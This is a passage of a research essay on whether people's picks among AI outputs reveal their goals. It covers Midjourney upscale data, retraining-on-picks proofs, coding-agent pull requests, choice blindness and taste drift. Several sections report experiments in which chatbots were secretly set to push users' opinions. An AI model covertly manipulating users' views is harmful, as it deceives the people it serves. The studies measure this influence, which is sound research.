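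Participants' inconsistency also limits how well anyone could predict these choices. They rated and ranked the four chatbots after each set of conversations, and the two measures agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o, given a participant's profile and the conversations, identified the favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

People's stated preferences were more stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own descriptions of a good AI system from two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. But a stable description can still be a poor guide to what someone will choose. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to compare situations in which they might want an AI system's help with writing. Participants said urgency mattered most,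 but it had almost no relation to their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take. Predictions based on what they said were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their behaviour.

### The missing experiment

These studies compare people's choices among AI outputs with surveys, descriptions and feedback, in which people say what they want without having to produce it. None compares the choices with work the same people made themselves. The single-researcher experiment in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* comes closest.

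Large records of people's choices among texts already exist. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) introduces a dataset of 317 million judgements by people such as editors, juries and voters on 2.8 million texts. But a record of which stories an editor accepted doesn't show what that editor would have written, or how much a lack of skill would have limited their writing.

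A better experiment might recruit several hundred people, from first-year students to experienced engineers, and give each of them a series of briefs for footbridges. Each person would do four tasks on different briefs, in random order and with equal time for each: draw a design alone, choose from eight AI proposals, choose from eight designs by other people, and write a paragraph about the bridge they wanted. The AI proposals and the human designs would need to be equally varied, and each person would need to make dozens of choices, since six conversations were too few in PRISM.

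The researchers would then give each kind of evidence to a model already trained on human-written text and measure how much it improved the model's predictions of what each person wanted. In most of the studies above, researchers tested their predictions against more choices of the same sort, which gives evidence from earlier choices an unfair advantage. A fairer test might be to predict which bridge people still want after walking across full-size virtual versions and seeing independent figures for cost and safety.

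If choosing reveals more than drawing because people can choose designs they couldn't produce, its advantage should be greatest for the least skilled designers. The advantage should also be about as large when people choose from human designs as when they choose from AI proposals. A larger advantage with AI proposals would suggest that they give people something to react to that human designs don't. If a written paragraph revealed people's goals as well as their choices did, even for people who can't draw a stable bridge, there would be little reason to think that choosing reveals goals that writing can't.

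## How much of the choice survives once the chosen output is published?

Researchers who run an experiment know every option each person saw. The public data used to train a later solver usually contains only the chosen output, often with no sign that anyone chose it.

### From four images to one

In early 2023, people were using Midjourney, a commercial image generator, publicly on the chat service Discord. A user typed a prompt, a bot replied with four images, and the user could request a larger version of one they liked, which Midjourney calls upscaling. The chat kept the prompt, the four images and the request, so an observer could still see the whole choice at that stage.

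*JourneyDB* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turned these chats into a public dataset for AI systems that interpret images. It includes 4,692,751 images that people had upscaled, along with the prompts, but leaves out the ones people had passed over. The dataset has about 2.7 images for each distinct prompt. People must often have upscaled several images from one set of four, or used the same prompt more than once, so an image in the dataset wasn't necessarily chosen over the other three in its set.

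The collection also leaves out every occasion when people wanted none of the four images. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) gathered a separate set of Midjourney chats and found that only 25% of prompts led to an upscale. They also point out that an upscale isn't always a sign of approval, since some people enlarge an image because it is so bad that it's funny, or to keep a record of their progress. The researchers expect such cases to have little effect overall.

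Editing is also hard to trace. Someone might upscale an image, repaint half of it in another program and post the result on a website. The chat would show which image they picked but not the repainting, and the finished picture on the website wouldn't show which half they had changed.

JourneyDB keeps the prompts, which many people leave out when they post a picture elsewhere. But Sun and colleagues removed Midjourney's settings from them, such as "-v 4", which selects a version of the image generator. For a test set of about 5,400 images, they also had 40 people delete any words that the picture didn't match. In one of their examples, the prompt is for a Pokémon picnic but the picture has no clear Pokémon, so "Pokémon" should be deleted. This makes sense for testing whether an AI system can describe a picture, but it also deletes what the person wanted and didn't get, which no one can tell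 from the picture alone.

Even an unedited prompt can mislead readers about what its writer cares about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that as people retried an image, their prompts grew longer and used more phrases such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which users believe produce better pictures. Someone who types "8K" may care about fine detail, or may have learned that the phrase improves Midjourney's images.

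The picture itself reveals little about the choice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a small image model to predict from four Midjourney images whether the person had upscaled any of them. It was right 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A small language model given only the prompt did slightly better, at 58.2%. Larger models might be more accurate, but people want very different things from Midjourney, so the images may not contain much information about the choice.

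JourneyDB consists of images paired with prompts, so a hundred similar images could reflect the tastes of a hundred people or of one enthusiast. Anyone who downloads the dataset knows that a machine made the images, but once somebody copies one to a blog, a program that gathers images from the web may treat it as a person's own work.

### Training on the winners alone

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, showed that an AI system trained on published picks can come to favour what people prefer without ever seeing a rejected option. They studied a system that trains on outputs people picked from its previous version, then offers new outputs for people to pick from, and repeats the cycle.

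In their model, the system makes K proposals independently, and a person picks one according to the same choice formula as before, with the rationality coefficient fixed at 1. If p(x) is the share of proposals that are of kind x, the share among published outputs is

p_next(x) = p(x) · H(x)

H(x) is K times the average chance that x wins when it appears with K − 1 other proposals from the same system. A kind of proposal that wins more often than average has an H above 1, so it makes up a larger share of published outputs than of proposals. Imitating what people published is enough to make the next version of the system propose that kind more often.

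Suppose half of the footbridges a system proposes have twisting decks and half are plain beams. People see two at a time, and they pick the twisting deck in 80% of mixed pairs. A twisting deck is paired with another twisting deck half the time, when its chance of being picked is 50%, and with a beam half the time, when its chance is 80%. Its average chance is 65%, so H is 2 × 0.65, or 1.3, and twisting decks go from 50% of proposals to 65% of published bridges. For beams, H is 0.7.

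Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average value of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of exp(r)) / (highest value of exp(r))

Here r is the reward, and the variance measures how much the proposals differ in value. In the bridge example, exp(r) is 4 for a twisting deck and 1 for a beam. The formula guarantees that the average of exp(r) rises by at least 0.28 in the first round, and it actually rises from 2.5 to 2.95. If all the proposals were equally good, people's picks would not change this average.

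H can never exceed K, so when people see four options, no kind can more than quadruple its share in one round. With a very large number of options, the new share becomes proportional to p(x) · exp(r(x)), and after t rounds

p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp(t · r(x))

where p_0 is the share in the original system's proposals. The same formula describes the ideal result of a standard way of training AI systems on preferences. Developers train a system to get high scores from a reward model, but subtract a penalty for moving away from the system they started with. If the penalty has weight w, the ideal result is proportional to p_0(x) · exp(r(x)/w). The two formulas match when w is 1/t. One round of publishing and retraining is like preference training with a penalty weight of 1, and ten rounds are like a weight of 0.1, which lets the system move much further towards whatever people pick.

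This supports the view that adoption reveals a lot. People's picks can steer later systems much as deliberate preference training does, even if nobody builds a reward model or saves a rejected output. But a system can tend to produce twisting decks without containing any estimate of how much people like them. It has learned how common they are in its training data, and their frequency there depends on both people's preferences and what the previous system offered.

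### Losing the beams

If each version of a model trains only on the outputs people picked from the previous version, the less popular options gradually disappear. In the bridge example, the share of twisting decks rises over five rounds from 50% to 65%, 79%, 89%, 95% and then 98%. People would still pick the beam in one mixed pair out of five, but only one published bridge in fifty is now a beam. Ferbach and colleagues proved that in the long run only the options with the highest reward survive.

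They also tried this with a small image generator trained on photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as planes, using software in place of people to choose the images. When the software favoured images that looked like planes, planes came to dominate the generator's output within ten rounds. In another experiment, the software favoured images that a classifier could label with confidence, whatever the label. Some kinds of thing still became more common than others, presumably because they were easier for the classifier to recognise. A later solver that saw only the published images could wrongly infer that the chooser preferred those subjects.

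Mixing in other data limits the damage. When two thirds of the training data was real photographs, the ten kinds stayed roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. In the bridge example, if half of each round's data were the original equal mix, the share of twisting decks would settle at about 64%. Ferbach and colleagues proved that when people choose from K outputs, the system stays within a fixed distance of the original data if picked outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data (a quarter when K is four), though this condition may be stricter than necessary.

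The proofs assume that everyone has the same reward function and that each new system copies its training data perfectly. A real system would add its own errors, which a later solver could easily mistake for preferences too.

### Working backwards from what people published

A later solver could recover people's preferences from the published bridges if it had data on how often an AI system had proposed each kind. H(x) is larger for kinds that people value more, so dividing each kind's published share by its proposed share ranks the kinds by preference. The ratio is 65/50, or 1.3, for twisting decks and 35/50, or 0.7, for beams.

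If the solver also knew that people saw two bridges at a time, it could work out the strength of the preference. Both bridges have twisting decks 25% of the time, and one of each kind appears 50% of the time. If w is the chance that the twisting deck wins a mixed pair, then

25% + 50% × w = 65%

so w is 80%. The twisting deck wins four times for every time it loses, which under the choice formula means a difference in reward of ln 4, or about 1.39. (The function ln is the reverse of exp.) The solver never sees a rejected bridge, but it can reconstruct what people must have rejected on average.

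In practice it may have neither the proposal rate nor the number of options. The table shows what the same 65% would mean under different assumptions.

| Proposals with a twisting deck | Options per pick | How often a twisting deck beats a beam | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 4 | 70% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 8 | 67% | 0.71 |
| 65% | Any number | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 2 | 23% | −1.19 |

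Assuming the wrong number of options changes the apparent strength of the preference but not its direction, whereas assuming the wrong proposal rate can reverse the direction. With two options per pick, the same published share could result from any proposal rate between about 41%, if people always picked the twisting deck, and about 81%, if they always picked the beam.

A developer who still had the old AI system could estimate the proposal rate by running it again and counting, but they would need to know what people had asked for and which version of the system they had used. JourneyDB keeps most of what people asked for but has dropped the version. DiffusionDB, a collection of 14 million images from another generator, Stable Diffusion, includes people's prompts and the images they got, but according to Don-Yehiya and colleagues it doesn't record which images people upscaled. Neither collection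 can supply what the other lacks, because they come from different generators.

Even the right proposal rate isn't enough to work out how people chose if the options resemble each other, as proposals from one AI system tend to. Suppose twisting decks and beams are equally common overall, but only 30% of pairs contain one of each, instead of the 50% expected by chance. The published share of twisting decks could then reach 65% only if people picked the twisting deck every time they were offered both. Assuming independent proposals, we would wrongly calculate that they picked it 80% of the time.

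The calculation also assumes that people publish something from every set. If they often give up when they see two beams, beams will make up a smaller share of published bridges than people's picks alone would produce, and the solver will overestimate how often people choose the twisting deck when a set contains both designs. Three quarters of the Midjourney prompts led to no upscale, so this error could be large.

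Unlabelled human work causes a different error. Suppose engineers drew half of the published bridges unaided, and 80% of those are beams, because beams are easier to draw, while the other 20% have twisting decks. The other half of the published bridges are picks from AI proposals, and 65% of those have twisting decks. Overall, 42.5% of the published bridges have twisting decks. A solver that treated them all as picks from equal numbers of beam and twisting-deck proposals would infer a preference for beams, even though the actual picks show a clear preference for twisting decks.

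After several rounds of retraining, the solver needs the proposal rate for each round. In the example above, it could still recover the 80% by comparing the fifth round's published share, about 98%, with the fourth's, about 95%. But by then only about one pair in ten contains both kinds of bridge, so it would need many more published bridges for an equally precise estimate. If it compared the 98% with the original 50%, it would wrongly infer that people almost never want a beam.

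### Several systems and several kinds of people

Losing track of who made each choice can hide preferences completely. Suppose half of all engineers pick the twisting deck in 80% of mixed pairs, and the other half pick the beam just as often. If both groups publish equally and the proposals are evenly split, half of the published bridges will have twisting decks, just as they would if no engineer had a preference. A record of who picked what would separate the two groups.

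The problem can get worse when different groups use different AI systems and each system trains on the other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* tested this with two image generators and simulated users. One generator's users preferred warm colours, and the other's preferred cool ones. At first, half of each generator's training data was real photographs and half was outputs the simulated users had picked. The researchers then added 2,000 more picked outputs to the warm generator's usual 8,000 training images in each round, which raised the share of picked outputs to 60%.

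If the warm generator got no more than 30% of its machine-made data from the cool one, the extra picks made its images suit its users better. In a setting where it relied more heavily on the cool generator, the extra picks made its images suit its users less, because too many of them reflected the other users' taste. When the generators depended strongly on each other, neither made images that its users liked much, and adding picks had little effect.

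More picks can make outputs worse even if they point in roughly the right direction. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* gives a mathematical example with one system that writes captions and another that turns captions into images. People's picks push the captions towards what people want. But the image system then adapts to the new captions, the caption system adapts to the new images, and the captions end up worse than before. The example uses numbers chosen to produce this result, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

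The researchers proved that two such systems also stabilize if each trains on enough real data in every round, and that the effect of machine-made data on how well they suit their users then grows at most in proportion to its share. But a later solver can't take a large number of published picks, by itself, as a sign that the data reflects any particular group's wishes.

### Records that keep the rejections

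Some public records do show what people turned down. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, someone who wants to change a project submits a pull request. The people who run the project either merge the change into their code or close the request. AI coding agents, which can write and edit software with little supervision, now submit large numbers of pull requests.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests that five agents had submitted by August 2025. For 33,596 of these, from more popular projects, the dataset includes the code changes, the reviewers' comments and a history of events. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that people had merged 71% of these 33,596. They merged 84% of documentation changes, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to speed up software.

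Merging code differs from picking one image out of four. The reviewer usually sees a single proposal and can merge it, ask for changes, write something else or leave the code alone. The code also has to work. Ehsani and colleagues found that each failed automatic check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%, so many of these decisions reveal more about whether the code worked than about what anyone wanted from it.

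The reasons for rejection reveal little about people's goals. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 pull requests that people hadn't merged. In 38% of cases, nobody had meaningfully engaged with the request. Another 23% duplicated other work, and 17% failed automatic tests. In only 4% of cases, reviewers said they didn't want the feature or objected to the change as excessive. One of these reviewers complained, "This is a LOT to review", which reflects the reviewer's available time as much as the code.

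The duplicates come closest to a choice among several options, because there were two proposals for the same job. But a reviewer may have closed the second only because the first was already in place.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers only pull requests with at least one human comment, where the reasons ought to be clearer. Of 353 rejections, 36% were clearly due to a technical failure by the agent. Another 31% concerned how the project was run, such as duplicates, inactivity or requests that were only tests. The remaining 33% had no visible reason. A later solver that took every rejection to mean the reviewer disliked the code would often be wrong.

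People also choose before the public record begins. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Copilot and Devin submit pull requests through their own accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them. The table shows whose account each agent uses, alongside the merge rates that Ehsani and colleagues found and the number of merged requests in which Peralta and colleagues could see a reviewer either giving feedback that the agent acted on or editing the code.

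| Agent | Account that submits | Merged | Merged after visible feedback or edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Developer's | 83% | 1 of 167 |
| Cursor | Developer's | 65% | 1 of 33 |
| Claude Code | Developer's | 59% | 0 of 8 |
| Devin | Its own | 54% | 25 of 107 |
| GitHub Copilot | Its own | 43% | 29 of 49 |

The three agents that use the developer's account have the highest merge rates and almost no visible corrections. One likely explanation is that developers review the agent's work in private, ask for changes and throw away bad attempts before submitting anything, so the public sees a proposal that has already been chosen. The person who submitted it may also be the one who merges it. Only 39.7% of the pull requests in the smaller AIDev group drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's.

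The agents also work on different projects and tasks, which could explain some of the pattern. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) adjusted the merge rates with a statistical model and put Claude Code ahead of Codex, at 84.3% to 73.5%, the reverse of their order in the table. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), which covers 71,677 pull requests from six agents, warns that a pattern across all agents may not hold for each one. A solver inferring what programmers prefer would have to account for these differences in projects and tasks, much as it would need the proposal rate for bridges.

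Developers who train AI systems on pull requests often discard the rejected ones. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 16.4 million pull requests, 24.5% of which were unmerged or unapproved. They removed those, along with requests from automated accounts and changes that didn't touch the main code, and trained on about 2 million of the rest. This makes sense for teaching a system to write good code, since imitating rejected changes could make its code worse.

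*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes a similar filter, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a recent family of open models, also describes keeping only merged requests. Some of the context survives. The K2-Horizon developers keep the discussion attached to each merged change. Zhu and colleagues add the original bug report or feature request when a pull request mentions one, because programmers often write only a reference number such as "Fixes #123". The added text restores something like the missing prompt, so a system can learn what somebody asked for as well as what somebody accepted.

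Filters that remove automated accounts would tend to drop pull requests from Copilot and Devin, which more often show people asking for changes. But they could let through merged work from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code under a developer's name, with no trace of the attempts the developer discarded.

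## Do people's choices among AI outputs reflect goals they already had?

Suppose a later solver had a perfect record of which bridges an AI system offered an engineer and which one the engineer chose. It still couldn't tell whether the engineer wanted such a bridge before the system proposed it. If the wish came from the system, the record is partly evidence about the system, and choosing reveals less about people than it seems to.

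This could happen in at least three ways. The engineer might accept a proposal without comparing it with anything, in which case the pick reveals almost nothing about their goals. They might have no preference until asked for one, then form it from whatever stands out, in which case they might choose differently tomorrow. Or they might see so many twisting decks that they come to like them. The pick would then reflect a real goal, but one that the system helped create.

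### Taking what is offered

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, the researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue that social media is good, and for the other half, that it is bad. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence.

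Some of this was convenience. The researchers scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (social media is good). Among people who finished in under 160 seconds, the assistant moved the score by 0.38, compared with 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But accepting suggestions saves time, so the fast writers may have finished quickly because they agreed with the assistant.

People wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took 11.5% whole from the assistant. About one person in four took nothing. People who seemed to disagree with the assistant beforehand accepted fewer suggestions, so what they accepted partly reflected views they already had. But about one in ten let the assistant write more than three quarters of the post. If they had published those posts, a later solver couldn't have told them apart from posts by people who chose carefully.

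People can also choose by position without knowing it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist. Because the stockings were identical, the experiment doesn't show that position would outweigh a real difference between two bridges.

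### Preferences made on the spot

Even careful choosers may not have had a preference before they chose. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews experiments in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked about them. In one, at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers considered two bets:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips |
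| Riskier | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips |

Gamblers offered a safer bet and a riskier one, each worth nine chips on average, chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer one put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough, while people choosing between bets focus more on the odds. Similarly, an engineer might choose an arch bridge from eight AI proposals yet be willing to spend more on one with a twisting deck.

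The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result. They drew up thirteen objections, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost heavily when their choices were inconsistent. This is somewhat reassuring about professional engineers, who work under similar conditions, but less so about someone who picks one picture on a website.

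One experiment suggests that people may not know what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People objected at the time in only 13% of these trials. Some justified the choice with a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

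Wu tried the same thing with AI outputs. Fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers, and in 200 trials the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They didn't report 91% of the swaps. One person had chosen an answer about why people call Lucifer the morning star. Shown the other answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, they praised its accuracy.

However, people may notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with colour photographs on a computer. People reported 56% of the swaps immediately. When the researchers later revealed the trick and asked which trials it had affected, the share of swaps reported at either point rose to 92%. People's pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Of the ten people who never spoke up, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures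 were part of the experiment. With black-and-white faces, the total share reported was only 72%.

I would therefore not take Wu's 91% to mean that people have no idea what they picked. Wu points out that when people stay silent, the wrong label stays in the training data whether or not they know what they picked.

 

Neither experiment settles whether people had a preference before they saw the options. A better test is whether people give the same answer when asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that real preferences tend to stay stable over time and when the wording changes, and to predict what people do. When they removed the least consistent raters from data on harmful prompts, the majority's verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts.

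They don't dismiss every preference that people form on the spot. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training an AI system on that preference can be reasonable. But a later solver usually can't check whether an engineer would have picked the same bridge again.

### Coming to like what one is shown

Jakesch and colleagues also tested whether the assistant changed what people thought. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media agreed that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The assistant that criticised social media shifted opinion about as far the other way. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% of people said its suggestions were unbalanced.

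The survey shows that people can later express as their own a view they took partly from a machine. It came minutes after a single task, so it can't show that people grow fond of things they see for years. Choosing may also influence people's views. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites several studies in which people came to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, though it notes that others dispute this.

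If AI systems were changing many people's tastes in the same direction, we might expect their work to become more alike, and *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises evidence that it does. Padmakumar and He found that people's essays varied less from one another when they wrote with a language model. Doshi and Hauser found that a model's ideas made individual stories better but more similar to one another. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made the writing more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

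But people can produce similar work without having similar tastes. If a thousand engineers with very different tastes all choose from much the same eight arches, they will publish much the same arches. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI (2026)* gives a reason to suspect that some of the change in people's work comes from the options AI offers them rather than from a change in their tastes. Students who had access to AI handed in essays with detectable traces of AI text, but when they wrote without it a week later, the traces were gone. They had still learned more about the topic than other students, so the AI had a lasting effect on what they knew.

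### When tastes and outputs change together

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, worked out what would happen if people's tastes did follow the outputs they saw. Their model has two rules. The first describes how the AI system changes:

p_next(x) = (1 − m) · p_ref(x) + m · p(x) · H(x)

Here p(x) is the share of the system's proposals that are of kind x, and H(x) measures how much people's picks raise or lower that share, as in the earlier model with fixed preferences. Picked outputs make up a share m of the training data. The rest is reference data, such as human work, in which kind x has a constant share p_ref(x).

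The other rule describes how people change:

w_next = (1 − a) · w + a · (average features of the new system's outputs)

The list w gives how much people like each feature, and the parameter a sets how quickly their tastes move towards what the system produces.

Suppose 20% of the bridges a system proposes have twisting decks and the rest are beams. People see two at a time and mildly prefer twisting decks. The system trains only on their picks, so m is 1, and their tastes move a tenth of the way towards its outputs each round. With β at 5 and starting weights of 0.55 for twisting decks and 0.45 for beams, the result is:

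| Rounds completed | Proposals with a twisting deck | How often a twisting deck beats a beam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 62% |
| 1 | 24% | 55% |
| 2 | 26% | 48% |
| 4 | 22% | 36% |
| 6 | 12% | 24% |
| 8 | 3% | 14% |

People get used to beams before twisting decks can become common. If their tastes had stayed fixed, twisting decks would have taken over. A later solver that studied the eighth round would correctly infer that people now prefer beams, but it would be wrong to infer that they always had.

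Wei and colleagues proved that when a system trains only on the outputs people pick, any distinctive kind of output can become the permanent winner, provided it has a large enough early lead in both the system's proposals and people's tastes. They also proved that with enough reference data in each round, the system and its users reach the same stable outcome wherever they start.

In the stable outcome, people's tastes match the average output. Those tastes depend on the choice of reference data, not on what people wanted at the start. The proof requires a great deal of reference data. By its formula, picked outputs could make up at most about 0.3% of the training data if β were 1, and about one part in ten billion if β were 5. This condition covers the worst case, so much less reference data may be enough in practice.

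The researchers used software to simulate users choosing among an image generator's outputs. When the generator trained only on these choices, users who began by preferring planes ended up with over 95% planes, and users who began by preferring cats ended up with mostly cats. Users whose tastes never changed would have produced the same results, so these runs provide little evidence about the effect of changing tastes. When 90% of the training data was real photographs, both groups got a fairly even mix. The simulated tastes shifted by only 1% each round, leaving about 82% of the original taste after all 20 rounds, so the even mix must have been due mostly to the photographs.

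Most importantly, Wei and colleagues assumed that tastes drift in this way and didn't measure whether they do. They cite experiments, such as the one by Jakesch and colleagues, which show that AI outputs can influence people, but not how fast tastes change over many rounds or whether older commitments pull them back.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured change over time in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue against their users' positions on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

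Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small effect. A single, openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved other participants' support by 21 points, although the researchers measured the change immediately afterwards.

The difference is partly because the covert arguments were rare and short. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings saw more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, and they were no more persuaded.

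This is evidence against a rapid drift caused by things people see in passing. It is weaker evidence about the engineer, who looks directly at the system's bridges every time they use it. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to the engineer's situation. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them. The favourable presentation moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half as much as the openly persuasive conversation did, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. So when people concentrate on a subject, a machine's slant can affect their opinions for weeks. It is still unknown whether years of looking at proposed bridges would change an engineer's taste.

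### Is human writing any freer of influence?

An engineer who works alone also gets their tastes from others, including textbooks, opinionated teachers and the designs that were winning prizes at the time. Jakesch and colleagues cite classic research in which people went along with a majority against their better judgement. If outside influence means that picks among AI outputs can't count as evidence of what people want, then much human-written text can't either.

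Human influences may be more varied than AI ones. Some teachers prefer arches and others prefer beams, so their influences partly cancel out across the profession. If most engineers use the same AI system, its bias shifts all their choices in the same direction. But a single national engineering syllabus would have the same effect, and people can use several AI systems. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance (2026)* suggests that a single general assistant may draw many writers towards similar ideas, while several specialised ones may expose them to a wider range.

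Jakesch and colleagues think a writing assistant may also influence people differently from an argument. Human co-writers tend to change each other's opinions gradually, but people with an assistant leaned towards its view from their first sentence. The researchers suspect that the suggestions interrupted people's thinking and led them to express a view that they then took to be their own. A colleague can also interrupt someone in the middle of a sentence, but a textbook can't.

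These look like differences of degree, but a large enough difference could still badly mislead a later solver. In one respect, the machine's influence is easier to deal with than that of an engineer's education, because a developer can rerun an old AI system.

### Can a choice stand in for a value?

Even a stable preference that AI did not shape may describe someone's values poorly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a preference is only a ranking of two options. It can mean that someone tends to choose one, enjoys it more or judges it better overall, and it leaves out why. They argue that people build preferences from reasons and from values such as beauty, honesty and health. A system needs to know these reasons and values to predict what someone would want in an unfamiliar situation.

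Sometimes people's values don't produce a ranking of their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say that one option is better or that the two are equally good. Whichever they choose, the record will look the same as if they had preferred it.

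The critique is weaker for narrow decisions. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, and a reward function can describe their choices well enough. The same is probably true of choosing between two steel beams for a footbridge, but it may not be true of deciding whether to replace a much-loved old bridge with a safer one.

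Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone reveal enough about the values behind them. They think language models may get closer to those values by learning from human text how people use words such as "helpful". Their view favours writing over choosing as evidence about values.

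## How much would this matter for an AI meant to know little about people?

A solver trained only on formal mathematics or molecules lacks the information about people that web text contains, such as how they use words like "helpful" and what they write in reviews, complaints and planning objections. The same adopted outputs could therefore provide most of that solver's information about people, while adding almost nothing to that of a solver trained on the whole web.

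Let X be people's goals, A the adopted outputs and D everything else in the training data. The information that the adopted outputs add is

I(X; A | D)

or the mutual information between goals and adopted outputs, given the rest of the data. The table returns to the engineer who values either durability or low cost and, offered one bridge of each kind, picks the kind they value 90% of the time.

| How sure the solver already was | Information it already had | Information the pick adds |
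|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits | 0.02 bits |

The pick supplies everything that the most ignorant solver knows about this goal, but less than 3% of what the best-informed one knows.

Adopted outputs aren't always more informative for a solver with less knowledge of people, because it may need other data to interpret them. For example, if 65% of published bridges have twisting decks, people may like or dislike such decks, depending on how often the AI system proposed them. A web-trained solver could infer which is true if its training data included a description of what the system usually proposes.

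### Molecules and their makers

Technical data can reveal a lot about people before any AI system proposes anything. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) linked molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of compounds and test results from scientific publications, to the papers' authors. They then trained a model to identify which of 1,815 prolific authors had published a molecule from its structure alone.

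The model's first guess at a molecule's author was right 27% of the time, and its top five guesses included the author 60% of the time. Five guesses based on how common each author was in the data would have included the right one about 0.15% of the time. The model's scores imply that a molecule's structure reduced uncertainty about its author by roughly 5.6 bits, whereas a choice among eight options can provide at most three bits. But the 5.6 bits are about who made the molecule, which is only a clue to what that person wanted.

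Blevins and Quigley also trained a model to predict whether a molecule would act on a particular protein. They gave it the protein's identity and the molecule's probable authors, but not the molecule's structure. It scored 0.652, where guessing scores 0.5, and a similar model that did see the structure scored 0.656. They conclude that a model can predict a molecule's effects largely by inferring chemists' goals and favourite targets. The result doesn't clearly show this, because simple models could recover many of a molecule's structural features from the list of probable authors alone.

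*Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) found similar traces in data on batteries, solar cells and other materials. In all five tasks tested, models given standard chemical descriptions predicted the author, journal and year of publication well above chance.

A solver trained on published molecules would therefore start with a fair amount of information about chemists. The AI outputs that people adopt could add to that information, but they are unlikely to be its only source.

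### What chemists pick

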